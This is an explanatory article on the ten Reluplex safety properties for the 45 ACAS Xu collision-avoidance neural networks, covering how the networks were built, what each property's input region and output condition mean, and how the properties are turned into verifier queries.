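# The ten Reluplex safety properties for the ACAS Xu networks and their use as a benchmark

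## The collision avoidance table and the 45 networks trained on it

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic with the aircraft's sensors and advises a left or right turn when another aircraft threatens to come too close. Its logic is stored in a very large table of numbers. In the mid-2010s, researchers at Stanford University and two partner laboratories trained neural networks to imitate an early version of that table using about a thousandth of the memory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then wrote ten safety properties that a set of 45 such networks ought to satisfy. They checked the properties with a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a neural network or finds an input that refutes it. Other research groups have since run their own verifiers on the same networks and properties, and VNN-COMP, the annual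 verifier competition, still used them in 2026.

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose logic engineers wrote as a large set of rules. The ACAS X program, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, set out to replace those rules with a table computed from a statistical model of how aircraft move. The version for large manned aircraft advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and the networks approximate only its horizontal logic, which advises turns. The ownship is the aircraft that receives the advice, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid.

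### How the table gets its scores

The model behind the table is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. At each step, the process is in one of a set of states and the decision maker picks an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and every step has a cost. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how this works for collision avoidance, using the vertical version of the system as an example. The states are the positions and velocities of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories. A near midair collision has a large cost, and issuing or reversing an advisory has a small one. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost.

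Dynamic programming finds those actions by working backwards in time. The designers first cut the continuous range of situations into a grid of discrete states. They begin with the states at the moment of potential collision, where the costs are known: very high if the aircraft meet, zero or nearly so if they miss. For a state one step earlier, the computer takes each action in turn and adds the cost of the action itself to the average cost of the states that might follow, weighted by their likelihood. The lowest of these sums becomes the cost of that state, and the calculation moves back another step. In symbols, the score Q of action a in state s is

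Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′),

where c is the immediate cost, P the probability of arriving in state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there.

Suppose, for illustration, that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. If flying straight on has a 2 percent chance of collision and a turn cuts it to 1 percent, the expected penalty is 20 without the turn and 11 with it, so turning is better. If the chances are a hundred times smaller, the expected penalties are 0.2 and 1.1, so flying straight on is better. A table built this way should therefore advise a turn when danger is near and no turn when it is remote, and most of the ten properties express some version of this.

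In flight, the system consults the table once per second. Because sensors are imperfect, it takes a set of likely states, averages each advisory's scores over them, and picks the advisory with the best average. Averaging requires the scores themselves, not just the best advisory in each state, so the networks had to learn the five scores for each state as well as their order.

### From two gigabytes to under three megabytes

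The table for horizontal advice covers 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. The full output of the dynamic programming took hundreds of gigabytes. The designers cut it by a factor of 180 by dropping states where the scores change smoothly, but it still took more than 2 GB. Modern computers can handle that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and the designers wanted a system that would run on hardware already in service. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) put the practical target at less than 120 MB.

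Ordinary compression did not shrink the table enough. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried using the table's symmetries, since a left turn against an intruder on one side mirrors a right turn against an intruder on the other. The most faithful compressed table took 813 MB and the crudest 173 MB. They also tried a single neural network with about 600,000 parameters, which took 2.4 MB.

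In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can swap them. The researchers therefore used a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) with extra penalties for errors that bring the best advisory and its rivals closer to swapping places. With a plain squared-error loss, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories in 72 to 74 percent of cases; with the altered loss, it reproduced 90 to 94 percent. Over all states, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in about 2 percent. The network was much less accurate on the order of the other advisories, with some difference in the top two in 24 percent of states and in the full ranking in 38 percent. Properties about the lowest score, which marks the best advisory, therefore concern something the loss function was designed to preserve, unlike properties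 about the highest score.

In simulation, the single network did slightly better than the table it was trained to imitate. Over 1.5 million simulated encounters, the weighted probability of a near midair collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, which also alerted slightly less often. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's output varying continuously, while the table's jumps between grid points, so the network sometimes alerts a few seconds sooner. They caution that their encounters concentrate on near misses, so the drop in alerts might not carry over to ordinary traffic.

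However, the single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup in tests that Julian and colleagues published in 2018. Speed matters because the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. They therefore split the data by two of the seven state variables, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained a separate small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one of these networks has to run for any given state, which eliminated the slowdown.

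The networks did not become part of the finished product. Stroeve and Kroon (2025) report in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* that the published ACAS Xu standard, numbered ED-275 in Europe and DO-386 in the United States, uses lookup tables totaling 5 GB. The 45 networks imitate an early prototype, so proving or refuting a property for them does not prove or refute it for the system that standards bodies later approved.

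### Inputs, advisories and the names of the networks

Seven variables describe an encounter. The units below are the ones Katz and colleagues give for the networks; the 2016 compression paper gives distances and speeds in metric units.

| Variable | Meaning | Unit and convention |
|---|---|---|
| ρ (rho) | Distance from ownship to intruder | Feet |
| θ (theta) | Direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, relative to the ownship's heading | Radians from −π to π, counter-clockwise; 0 is straight ahead, positive is left, negative is right |
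| ψ (psi) | Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading | Radians from −π to π, counter-clockwise; 0 is the same direction, π or −π the opposite one |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | Feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | Feet per second |
| τ (tau) | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | Seconds |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | One of the five advisories |

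The angle θ gives the direction from the ownship to the intruder, and ψ gives the direction in which the intruder flies. An intruder directly ahead and flying straight towards the ownship has θ = 0 and ψ = π. An intruder directly to the left and flying to the right has θ = π/2 and ψ = −π/2, because its heading is a quarter turn clockwise from the ownship's. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots.

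The variable τ is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and it adds the vertical dimension to an otherwise two-dimensional view from above. At τ = 0 the aircraft have no vertical separation left, and only horizontal distance keeps them apart. At τ = 100 they have 100 seconds before their altitudes conflict, so an intruder that looks dangerously close from above may pose no immediate threat.

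There are five possible advisories. Clear-of-conflict (COC) means that no turn is needed. Weak left and weak right call for a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right call for one at 3 degrees per second. The networks that Katz and colleagues checked give each advisory a score, and the one with the lowest score is the advice given. "COC is minimal" therefore means that the network advises no turn, and "COC is maximal" means that it ranks COC as the worst of the five. Both compression papers use the opposite sign, maximizing a reward instead of minimizing a cost, so they define the chosen action as the one with the highest value.

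The previous advisory has five possible values and the grid for τ has nine, which gives the 45 networks. Each network has a name of the form N(x,y), where x stands for the previous advisory and y for the value of τ:

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: previous advisory | COC | weak left | weak right | strong left | strong right | – | – | – | – |
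| y: τ in seconds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

N(2,3) is the network used when the last advisory was weak left and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 5 seconds. Both indices are positions in a list, so the 3 does not mean three seconds.

Since the choice of network already fixes a_prev and τ, each network takes only the other five variables as inputs. They pass through six hidden layers of 50 units each, 300 units in all, to five outputs, one score per advisory. Every unit in a layer receives the values of all units in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results together with a constant called a bias. In the hidden layers the sum then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function

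ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output layer leaves the sums as they are. Counting weights and biases gives 13,305 parameters per network and just under 600,000 for all 45, or about 2.4 MB at four bytes each. The networks that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen describe are slightly smaller, with 45 units per layer, so their simulation results belong to close relatives of the Reluplex networks and may not match them in detail.

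The ReLUs make these networks hard to analyze. If we knew whether each of the 300 units had a positive or negative sum, the network would reduce to a linear formula that standard methods handle quickly. But there are up to 2^300 combinations of signs, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem of checking such a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A verifier has to rule out most of the combinations without checking them one by one.

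### What it means for a property to hold

A property has two parts. The first is an input region: a range for each of the five inputs, for example all encounters in which the intruder is close, nearly straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The second is a condition on the scores, for example that COC does not have the lowest one. The property states that for every input x in the region R, the scores N(x) meet the condition C:

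for all x in R: C(N(x)).

The region contains infinitely many inputs, so no program can confirm the statement by trying them one at a time. A verifier instead searches for a counterexample, an x in R for which C(N(x)) is false. Finding one shows that the property is violated. If the verifier can prove that none exists, the property holds everywhere in the region. In the example, the verifier looks for an encounter within the given ranges in which the score of COC is no higher than any of the other four. Such an encounter must satisfy a few linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs, along with the network equations that relate them.

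A verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) when it finds a counterexample, which means the network violates the property, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) when it proves that none exists, which means the property holds. Newcomers often read these terms from logic backwards. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network and reading the scores, but an UNSAT answer can't be checked this way, so trust in it depends on trust in the verifier. If the verifier times out before reaching either answer, the property remains unresolved.

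Engineers already tested collision avoidance logic by simulating many encounters, 1.5 million in the case that Katz and colleagues cite, and counting how often things went wrong, a method that remains useful. For a table with nearest-neighbor lookup, a finite check can in principle be complete, because every input leads to one of a finite number of entries. But a network computes a separate output for every point between the grid points, so good behavior at two neighboring points does not guarantee good behavior between them. Even a coarse grid of 100 values for each of the five inputs has ten billion points, several thousand times the number of simulated encounters, and would still leave the inputs between those points unchecked.

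Simulating a whole encounter between two aircraft shows whether they come too close, which the properties do not establish. Each property concerns the scores at a single instant, so a proof that a network advises a turn throughout some region does not show that the turn comes soon enough to prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested closing this gap by combining their method with earlier work that sought regions in which an ACAS X table provably avoids collisions.

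## How the properties were drawn from the table's behavior, 2016 to 2017

The designers first judged the networks by eye, using top-down plots of the advisories around the ownship. The ownship sits at the origin, and the color at each point shows which advisory the ownship would get if the intruder were there. In 2016 Julian and colleagues used these plots to compare the score table with its compressed versions, and a year later Katz and colleagues included one in the Reluplex paper. Each plot varies only the distance ρ and the angle θ, with the intruder's heading, the two speeds, τ and the previous advisory held fixed.

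Both papers show a head-on encounter at τ = 0 in which the previous advisory was COC. The plot breaks up into solid areas of a single color, some for COC and some for turns. The edges of these areas are jagged in the table's plot and smooth in the network's. Katz and colleagues expected the advice to be consistent throughout each area, but a plot drawn from a finite sample of points can't establish that. They therefore set out to prove properties of three kinds:

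- The system gives no unnecessary turn advisories.
- Alerting regions, the areas where the system advises a turn, are uniform and contain no inconsistent advice.
- Strong turns do not appear when τ is high.

### From a plot to a property

Turning part of a plot into a property takes a few choices, as φ5 illustrates. The first is the network, here N(1,1), which is for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0. The second is the intruder's heading, which in φ5 is almost exactly opposite to the ownship's. The third is a patch within a single advisory's area on the plot for that network and heading. In φ5 the patch is small and lies ahead of the ownship and to its left. Ranges for the two speeds then extend the patch to encounters that the plot leaves out. The property requires the advisory that fills the patch, strong right, to have the lowest score.

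Katz and colleagues do not describe such a procedure, but the regions fit it well. φ5 and φ6 concern the same network and heading as the plot they printed, and φ9 and φ10 concern head-on headings on other networks. Each region also has to keep some distance from the edge of its area, because a tiny approximation error can move the edge, and a property whose region crossed it would fail even on an excellent network.

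The table below describes the ten properties in plain words and matches each to the closest aim. Katz and colleagues do not sort the properties by aim, so the matches are based on the properties' wording.

| Property | Situation and expected advice | Nearest aim |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score of COC stays below a fixed limit | No unnecessary turns (loosely) |
| φ2 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC is not the worst advisory | No unnecessary turns (loosely) |
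| φ3 | Intruder close ahead, flying towards the ownship: COC is not the best advisory | None |
| φ4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: COC is not the best advisory | None |
| φ5 | Intruder near and to the left: strong right | Uniform alerting regions |
| φ6 | Intruder far away: COC | No unnecessary turns |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | No strong turns at high τ |
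| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | No strong turns at high τ; no unnecessary turns |
| φ9 | Intruder near and to the right, previous advisory weak right: strong left | Uniform alerting regions |
| φ10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left: COC | No unnecessary turns |

φ3 and φ4 are the awkward cases. The three aims concern turns that are needless, inconsistent or too strong, and none of them mentions a turn that fails to appear when the aircraft needs one. The two properties come under uniformity only if one treats a COC advisory close ahead of the ownship as a hole in an alerting region. Yet a missing alert is the most dangerous error on the list, and Katz and colleagues mention the proof that COC never appears for a close intruder on a collision course among the main results in their introduction.

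φ1 and φ2 fit their aim only loosely. A low score for COC makes it more likely to be the advice, but neither property requires COC to have the lowest score. A network could satisfy both and still advise a turn at every point in the region. φ5 to φ10 have a further thing in common: Katz and colleagues describe all six as checks for consistent behavior in a specific region, so the second aim covers them in a broad sense.

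### The reasoning behind each group

COC is the expected advisory for a distant intruder because, under the costs in the table, the risk is too small to justify a turn. In *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, Kuper (2017), a researcher at Intel Labs whose group sponsored the Stanford work, explains that needless turns are wasteful and, on piloted aircraft, can lead to alarm fatigue, in which pilots stop heeding the warnings.

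φ6 restricts the intruder's bearing and heading as well as its distance, because two fast aircraft flying towards each other can cover the minimum distance of 12,000 feet in five seconds. It includes only intruders that are more than about 40 degrees off the ownship's nose and flying in nearly the opposite direction to the ownship. Such an intruder either passes more than 7,000 feet to the side or is already behind the ownship and moving away. The Reluplex paper's short description, that the network advises COC if the intruder is "sufficiently far away", omits the conditions on bearing and heading.

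φ3 and φ4 cover the two ways of running into something straight ahead. In φ3 the aircraft fly towards each other, and in φ4 the ownship catches up with a slower intruder. Both properties merely rule out COC. They leave the direction and strength of the turn open, which makes sense for an intruder dead ahead, where left and right are about equally good.

When the intruder is off to one side, the direction of the turn matters. In the φ5 region, the intruder flies almost parallel to the ownship, in the opposite direction and on a track slightly to the left, though Katz and colleagues describe it as approaching from the left. A right turn widens the gap, while a left turn would cross the intruder's track. The turn should also be strong, because the aircraft are a few hundred feet apart with no vertical separation. In φ9, the intruder is on the right and the required advisory is a strong left.

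Vertical separation gives the ownship time. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second changes its heading by 90 degrees in half a minute, so with 100 seconds until the altitudes conflict, a weak turn now or a strong one later should be enough. Julian and colleagues confirm in their 2018 paper that raising τ shrinks the region of strong advisories, but φ7 requires that there be none at all. It covers every direction and heading and distances up to about 60,000 feet, so a strong advisory anywhere in that range would violate it. The plots in the 2016 paper stop at τ = 60 and don't show whether the table itself meets this standard at τ = 100.

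φ8 takes a much smaller region at the same τ, with the intruder behind the ownship, to its right, and flying in roughly the same direction. It allows COC or a continued weak left, and excludes a right turn as well as a strong left.

### How the previous advisory changes the answer

φ8 permits the weak left because the table favors continuity. Every reversal has a cost, and in the 2018 plots a previous advisory of weak right shifts the advice towards right turns. φ9 tests the limits of this preference. The previous advisory was weak right, but the intruder is now near and on the right, so the network should switch to a strong left despite the cost of reversing.

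The preference for continuity is a problem for φ2. Julian and colleagues describe a penalty that the table adds to COC if the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight. The penalty is meant to keep the system from ending an alert while a collision is still ahead. As they describe it, the penalty applies at any distance. In their example, COC at long range scores about zero where the penalty doesn't apply and at least 15 points worse where it does.

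The region of φ2 includes part of that band, since it covers slow intruders in any direction, including straight ahead. Katz and colleagues specified the property only for the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, which are the ones where the penalty can apply. At the distance they chose, about 56,000 feet, a stationary intruder is in the band if it lies within roughly 4 degrees of the ownship's nose. COC may well be the worst advisory there in the table, and φ2 did fail on most of the networks. Approximation errors probably contribute too, since Julian and colleagues found that their networks reproduced the band badly, especially far from the ownship. It is unclear whether the Reluplex networks were trained on exactly this version of the table, because its designers revised the values over time.

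φ10 also combines a distant intruder with a previous turn, but its region avoids the band. The intruder is at least 36,000 feet away, well to the left and flying the opposite way, so it will pass more than 20,000 feet to the side if it has not passed already. That makes COC a reasonable thing to demand even after a strong left. A complete system might still keep turning, however. The one that Julian and colleagues describe adjusts the scores before it picks an advisory, and one adjustment makes COC and weak turns less attractive after a strong turn. The ten properties concern the scores as they leave the network.

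### Why φ3 and φ4 leave out three networks

Katz and colleagues checked φ3 and φ4 on 42 networks and left out N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). For these three networks, the previous advisory is COC and τ is 60, 80 or 100 seconds. They give no reason for leaving them out, and later papers that use the properties do not appear to give one either.

A likely reason is that, at large vertical separation, a nearby intruder can be less dangerous than a distant one. In 2017, Kuper pointed out that in a head-on plot with large vertical separation, the area directly in front of the ownship is COC. An intruder there is too far above or below to close the vertical gap before the aircraft pass each other, while an intruder farther ahead has more time to close it.

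The regions of φ3 and φ4 support this. In φ3 the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass within a second. In φ4 the ownship gains on the intruder by at least 200 feet per second and overtakes it within nine seconds. In either case, if both aircraft keep flying straight and their altitudes conflict only after 60 seconds, they will be more than 10,000 feet apart by then, so a turn would gain nothing.

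By this arithmetic, COC would also be acceptable in φ3 at τ = 5, but the property holds there, so the point at which the table switches from a turn to COC must depend on the costs and probabilities in its model. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why the properties still cover the networks for τ of 60 seconds or more when the previous advisory was a turn. A plausible explanation is the penalty on COC, which applies after a turn whenever straight flight brings the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other. In both regions they are already closer than that. If the previous advisory was COC, there is no penalty, and COC can have the lowest score.

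Later results are consistent with this account. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports exactly three violations of each property across all 45 networks. *NNV* (2020), a paper on another verifier, reports the violations of φ3 on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). The violations of φ4 must be on the same three networks, because Katz and colleagues had already proved φ4 on the other 42. Katz and colleagues may have known from the table that COC was right in these cases, or they may have tested the three networks, seen the violations and excluded those networks. The violations alone do not prove that COC is the right advice, since a badly trained network would produce them too.

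According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the competition follows later work by the Reluplex authors and checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, including the three originally omitted for φ3 and φ4. SAT is therefore the correct answer for φ3 and φ4 on those three networks, even if their advice is sensible.

### Who chose the properties

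Kuper credits the list of properties to the Stanford team. Two of the five Reluplex authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the table, so the team knew its behavior firsthand. Kuper adds that the list is far from exhaustive and that working out which properties matter is itself a challenge. Kuper compares this to computer security, where nobody can say whether a program is secure without first deciding which attacks to consider. Similarly, somebody has to decide what behavior would make a network safe before a verifier can prove anything useful about it.

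The choice of networks shows how selective the list is. Kuper explains that some properties need only one or a few of the 45 networks because their wording rules out the rest. This explanation fits φ8, which names a previous advisory and a large vertical separation, but it fits φ7 less well, because φ7 mentions only the vertical separation and would apply equally to the networks for the other four previous advisories at τ = 100. The descriptions of φ5 and φ6 name neither a previous advisory nor a value of τ, yet Katz and colleagues checked both on N(1,1) alone.

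The list also has no property that mirrors another. For example, φ5 covers an intruder on the left, but no property requires N(1,1) to advise a strong left when the intruder is in the matching position on the right. The two cases are nearly symmetrical in the table, but training does not guarantee that a network preserves the symmetry, so a proof for one side does not establish the result for the other.

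*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead derives properties from a trained network. Its method looks for patterns in hidden-unit values that go with a particular advisory, then uses Reluplex to prove that inputs matching the pattern always receive that advisory. Domain experts confirmed that a property of the ACAS Xu network found this way was valid and new, which supports Kuper's point that the original ten are incomplete.

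It is not known how the Stanford team set the numerical limits. Katz and colleagues do not explain, for instance, why the distance limit in φ1 and φ2 is 55,947.691 feet. They also report no systematic check of the ten regions against the table. Such a check was possible because the table is finite, and it would have shown whether the table itself has the properties. They did compare the network with the table for the counterexample to φ8, where the two disagreed. For φ2, they judged the violations acceptable only after Reluplex had found them, which suggests that they had not already checked that region against the table.

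## The ten properties stated exactly

An appendix to the Reluplex paper defines each property by a short description, the networks to test it on, bounds on the five inputs, and a condition on the scores. The table gives the last three as Katz and colleagues wrote them. "Lowest" and "highest" refer to scores, and the action with the lowest score is the network's advice.

| | ρ (ft) | θ (rad) | ψ (rad) | v_own (ft/s) | v_int (ft/s) | Required output | Networks |
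|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | Score of COC at most 1,500 | All 45 |
| φ2 | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | COC not highest | The 36 with x ≥ 2 |
| φ3 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | ≥ 3.10 | ≥ 980 | ≥ 960 | COC not lowest | All except N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
| φ4 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | ≥ 1,000 | 700 to 800 | COC not lowest | All except N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
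| φ5 | 250 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 400 | 0 to 400 | Strong right lowest | N(1,1) |
| φ6 | 12,000 to 62,000 | 0.7 to π, or −π to −0.7 | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | COC lowest | N(1,1) |
| φ7 | 0 to 60,760 | −π to π | −π to π | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Neither strong right nor strong left lowest | N(1,9) |
| φ8 | 0 to 60,760 | −π to −0.75π | −0.1 to 0.1 | 600 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | Weak left or COC lowest | N(2,9) |
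| φ9 | 2,000 to 7,000 | −0.4 to −0.14 | −π to −π + 0.01 | 100 to 150 | 0 to 150 | Strong left lowest | N(3,3) |
| φ10 | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to π | −π to −π + 0.01 | 900 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | COC lowest | N(4,5) |

In the angle columns, π stands for 3.141592, the rounded value in the appendix. Where the table gives only a lower or an upper limit, the missing limit comes from the networks' input range, which is 0 to 60,760 feet for distance, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship's speed, and 0 to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder's.

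These unstated limits affect how much a proof establishes. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that violate such properties, copies the inequalities literally, so distance and ownship speed in φ1 have no upper limit. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores can grow without limit as an input grows. A proof of φ1 over this infinite region would therefore be a far stronger result than one for distances up to 60,760 feet. In φ6, the stated limit of 62,000 feet is 1,240 feet beyond the networks' range.

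The last column adds up to 171 property-network pairs, spread unevenly. Together, φ5 to φ10 cover only five networks, none with strong right as the previous advisory. Only φ1 applies to N(1,7) and N(1,8).

### What each region covers

A region can be measured by its share of the input space. This share is the product of five fractions, one for each input, where each fraction is the width of the permitted range divided by the width of the full range. In φ1 the distances span 4,812 of 60,760 feet, or 7.9 percent, each speed is limited to 5 percent of its full range, and the angles are unrestricted. The share is 0.079 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one part in 5,000.

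This measure doesn't account for how often an encounter occurs or how dangerous it is, but it shows how specific most of the properties are. Apart from φ7's, no region covers more than about 0.1 percent of the input space. For the 40 networks to which only φ1 to φ4 apply, the regions total about 0.02 percent.

**φ1 and φ2** share a region at the edge of the input space. The ownship flies at 678 knots or more, near the top of its range, and the intruder moves at 0 to 36 knots. The intruder can be in any direction. If it is straight ahead, the ownship will reach it in 44 to 56 seconds, even though it is described as "distant".

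**φ3** covers head-on encounters that make up about one part in 40 million of the input space. The intruder is within 3.4 degrees of the ownship's nose, and if neither aircraft turns, they will pass within about 150 feet of each other. The intruder's distance varies by only 300 feet across the region, which excludes intruders at 1,400 or 1,900 feet. Both aircraft must fly at about 570 knots or more, roughly the speed of sound at an airliner's cruising altitude.

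The headings in φ3 are lopsided too. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 allows the intruder's heading to deviate from head-on by up to 2.4 degrees, but only towards the ownship's left. It excludes the mirror-image headings, from −π to −3.10, although the range for θ is symmetric.

**φ4** fixes ψ at exactly 0, so the intruder flies in precisely the same direction as the ownship. The region spans a range in the other four inputs but has no width in ψ, so its share of the input space is zero. Even within the slice where ψ = 0, it takes up only about one part in 700,000. A proof of φ4 does not cover an intruder whose heading differs by a hundredth of a degree. The network's output is continuous, so the scores will change little over that angle, but how far the result extends depends on how much COC's score exceeds the lowest score.

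**φ5** has the smallest region of any property whose region has volume, about one part in 176 million. The intruder is 11 to 23 degrees to the left and between 250 and 400 feet away. Aviation authorities usually count two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a near midair collision, so every encounter in φ5 already meets the horizontal part of that definition. The intruder passes the ownship within four seconds, and even a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by only 12 degrees in that time. φ5 therefore tests whether the network gives the right advice at very close range more than whether it prevents a collision.

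**φ6** covers about one part in 2,000 of the input space. It allows every speed and most distances, but it is small because the intruder's heading must be within 0.3 degrees of the exact opposite of the ownship's. **φ10** covers about one part in 29,000. It allows twice the deviation in heading, but it narrows the distances and speeds and includes only intruders on the left.

**φ7** covers almost the whole input space of N(1,9), missing only the ends of the angle ranges, where 3.141592 is less than a millionth of a radian short of π. It is the only property that amounts to a general rule for a network.

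**φ8** has the next largest region, about one part in 920. The intruder is in the 45-degree sector behind the ownship and to its right, and its heading is within 6 degrees of the ownship's. Both aircraft fly at 355 knots or more, and either may be faster. The distance is unrestricted, so the region includes an intruder that is close behind and about to overtake the ownship, and one that is far behind and falling further back.

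**φ9** covers slow aircraft. The ownship flies at 59 to 89 knots and the intruder at no more than 89. The intruder is 8 to 23 degrees to the right, on a nearly opposite course that would take it past the ownship at a distance of roughly 280 to 2,700 feet. The aircraft would take 6 to 69 seconds to pass each other, so a turn can make far more difference than in φ5. The region takes up about one part in 32 million of the input space.

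Five of the ten properties place the intruder's heading close to the opposite of the ownship's. φ3 uses values just below π, while φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 use values just above −π. Although π and −π are the same heading, they are opposite ends of the network's input range, and nothing in the network's structure forces its scores at the two ends to agree. A proof for headings near −π therefore does not carry over to headings near π.

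### How much each output condition demands

φ1 is the only property that limits a score in absolute terms. The other nine compare scores with one another. If COC scores 1,400 and every other advisory scores 0, the network satisfies φ1 and advises a turn. If COC scores 1,600 and every other advisory 2,000, it violates φ1 and advises COC, which is presumably what a pilot would want for a distant intruder.

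φ2 does concern the order of the scores, but it is much weaker than the statement "the network advises COC". Suppose the scores are 5 for weak left, 6 for weak right, 8 for strong left, 20 for COC and 21 for strong right. The network advises weak left and ranks COC fourth out of five, yet φ2 holds at that point because strong right is worse still. Five different scores can come in 120 orders. COC has the highest score in 24 of them, so φ2 permits the other 96. A requirement that COC be the advice would permit only 24.

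Because φ2 is a weak requirement, its violations are more informative. At a counterexample, the network ranks COC last, below all four turn advisories, so it also fails the stronger requirement to advise COC.

Each of the remaining eight properties requires the advice to belong to a permitted set, and the size of that set differs between properties.

| Properties | Permitted advice | Orders of the five scores that satisfy the condition |
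|---|---|---|
| φ3, φ4 | Any of the four turns | 96 of 120 |
| φ7 | COC, weak left, weak right | 72 of 120 |
| φ8 | COC, weak left | 48 of 120 |
| φ5, φ6, φ9, φ10 | One advisory | 24 of 120 |

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide from the company behind MATLAB, groups the properties in much the same way. It treats the four in the last row as robustness requirements, which means the network must give one fixed answer throughout a region. It treats φ3, φ4, φ7 and φ8 as variants of this requirement with several acceptable answers. The guide multiplies all scores by −1, so its φ1 requires the COC score to be at least −1,500, and its other properties swap "lowest" and "highest".

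A property that permits several advisories can hold even when a network's advice is erratic. For example, φ3 would still hold if a network advised a strong left at one point in the φ3 region and a strong right at a neighboring point. φ7 allows weak turns everywhere, including where no turn is necessary. Only the properties that permit a single advisory guarantee the same advice throughout their regions.

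### From property to query

A verifier searches for a counterexample by keeping the property's input region and negating its output condition. For φ1, a counterexample is an input in that region at which the COC score exceeds 1,500.

Negating the other conditions takes more care because most verifiers accept only conjunctions, which are lists of conditions that must all be true. Reluplex, for example, checks whether a conjunction of linear inequalities and ReLU equations has a solution. A disjunction, in which at least one condition must be true, has to be split into several queries.

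φ3 needs only one. It fails where COC has the lowest score, which is a conjunction of four inequalities. Writing y for a score and abbreviating weak and strong turns as WL, WR, SL and SR, the query is

y_COC ≤ y_WL and y_COC ≤ y_WR and y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR.

φ5 works the other way round. Here the property itself is a conjunction, because strong right must beat each of the other four advisories. It fails as soon as any one of them beats strong right:

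y_COC < y_SR or y_WL < y_SR or y_WR < y_SR or y_SL < y_SR.

That is a disjunction with four parts, so φ5 becomes four queries over the same input region. φ5 is proved only if the verifier returns UNSAT for all four, and a single SAT refutes it. If three return UNSAT and the fourth times out, φ5 remains unresolved.

Input regions can also need splitting. A verifier normally takes one interval per input, which makes the region a five-dimensional box. φ6 has two intervals for θ, one on each side of the ownship, so it needs two boxes. The property can fail in four ways in each box, which makes eight queries. The two boxes meet directly behind the ownship and form one continuous region in physical space. The split is necessary only because the range of θ starts and ends at that point.

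| Property | A counterexample is an input in the region at which | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | COC scores above 1,500 | 1 |
| φ2 | COC scores at least as high as each of the four turns | 1 |
| φ3, φ4 | COC scores no higher than each of the four turns | 1 each |
| φ5 | COC, weak left, weak right or strong left scores below strong right | 4 |
| φ6 | One of the four turns scores below COC | 4 in each of 2 boxes |
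| φ7 | Strong left has the lowest score, or strong right does | 2 |
| φ8 | Weak right, strong left or strong right scores below both COC and weak left | 3 |
| φ9 | COC, weak left, weak right or strong right scores below strong left | 4 |
| φ10 | One of the four turns scores below COC | 4 |

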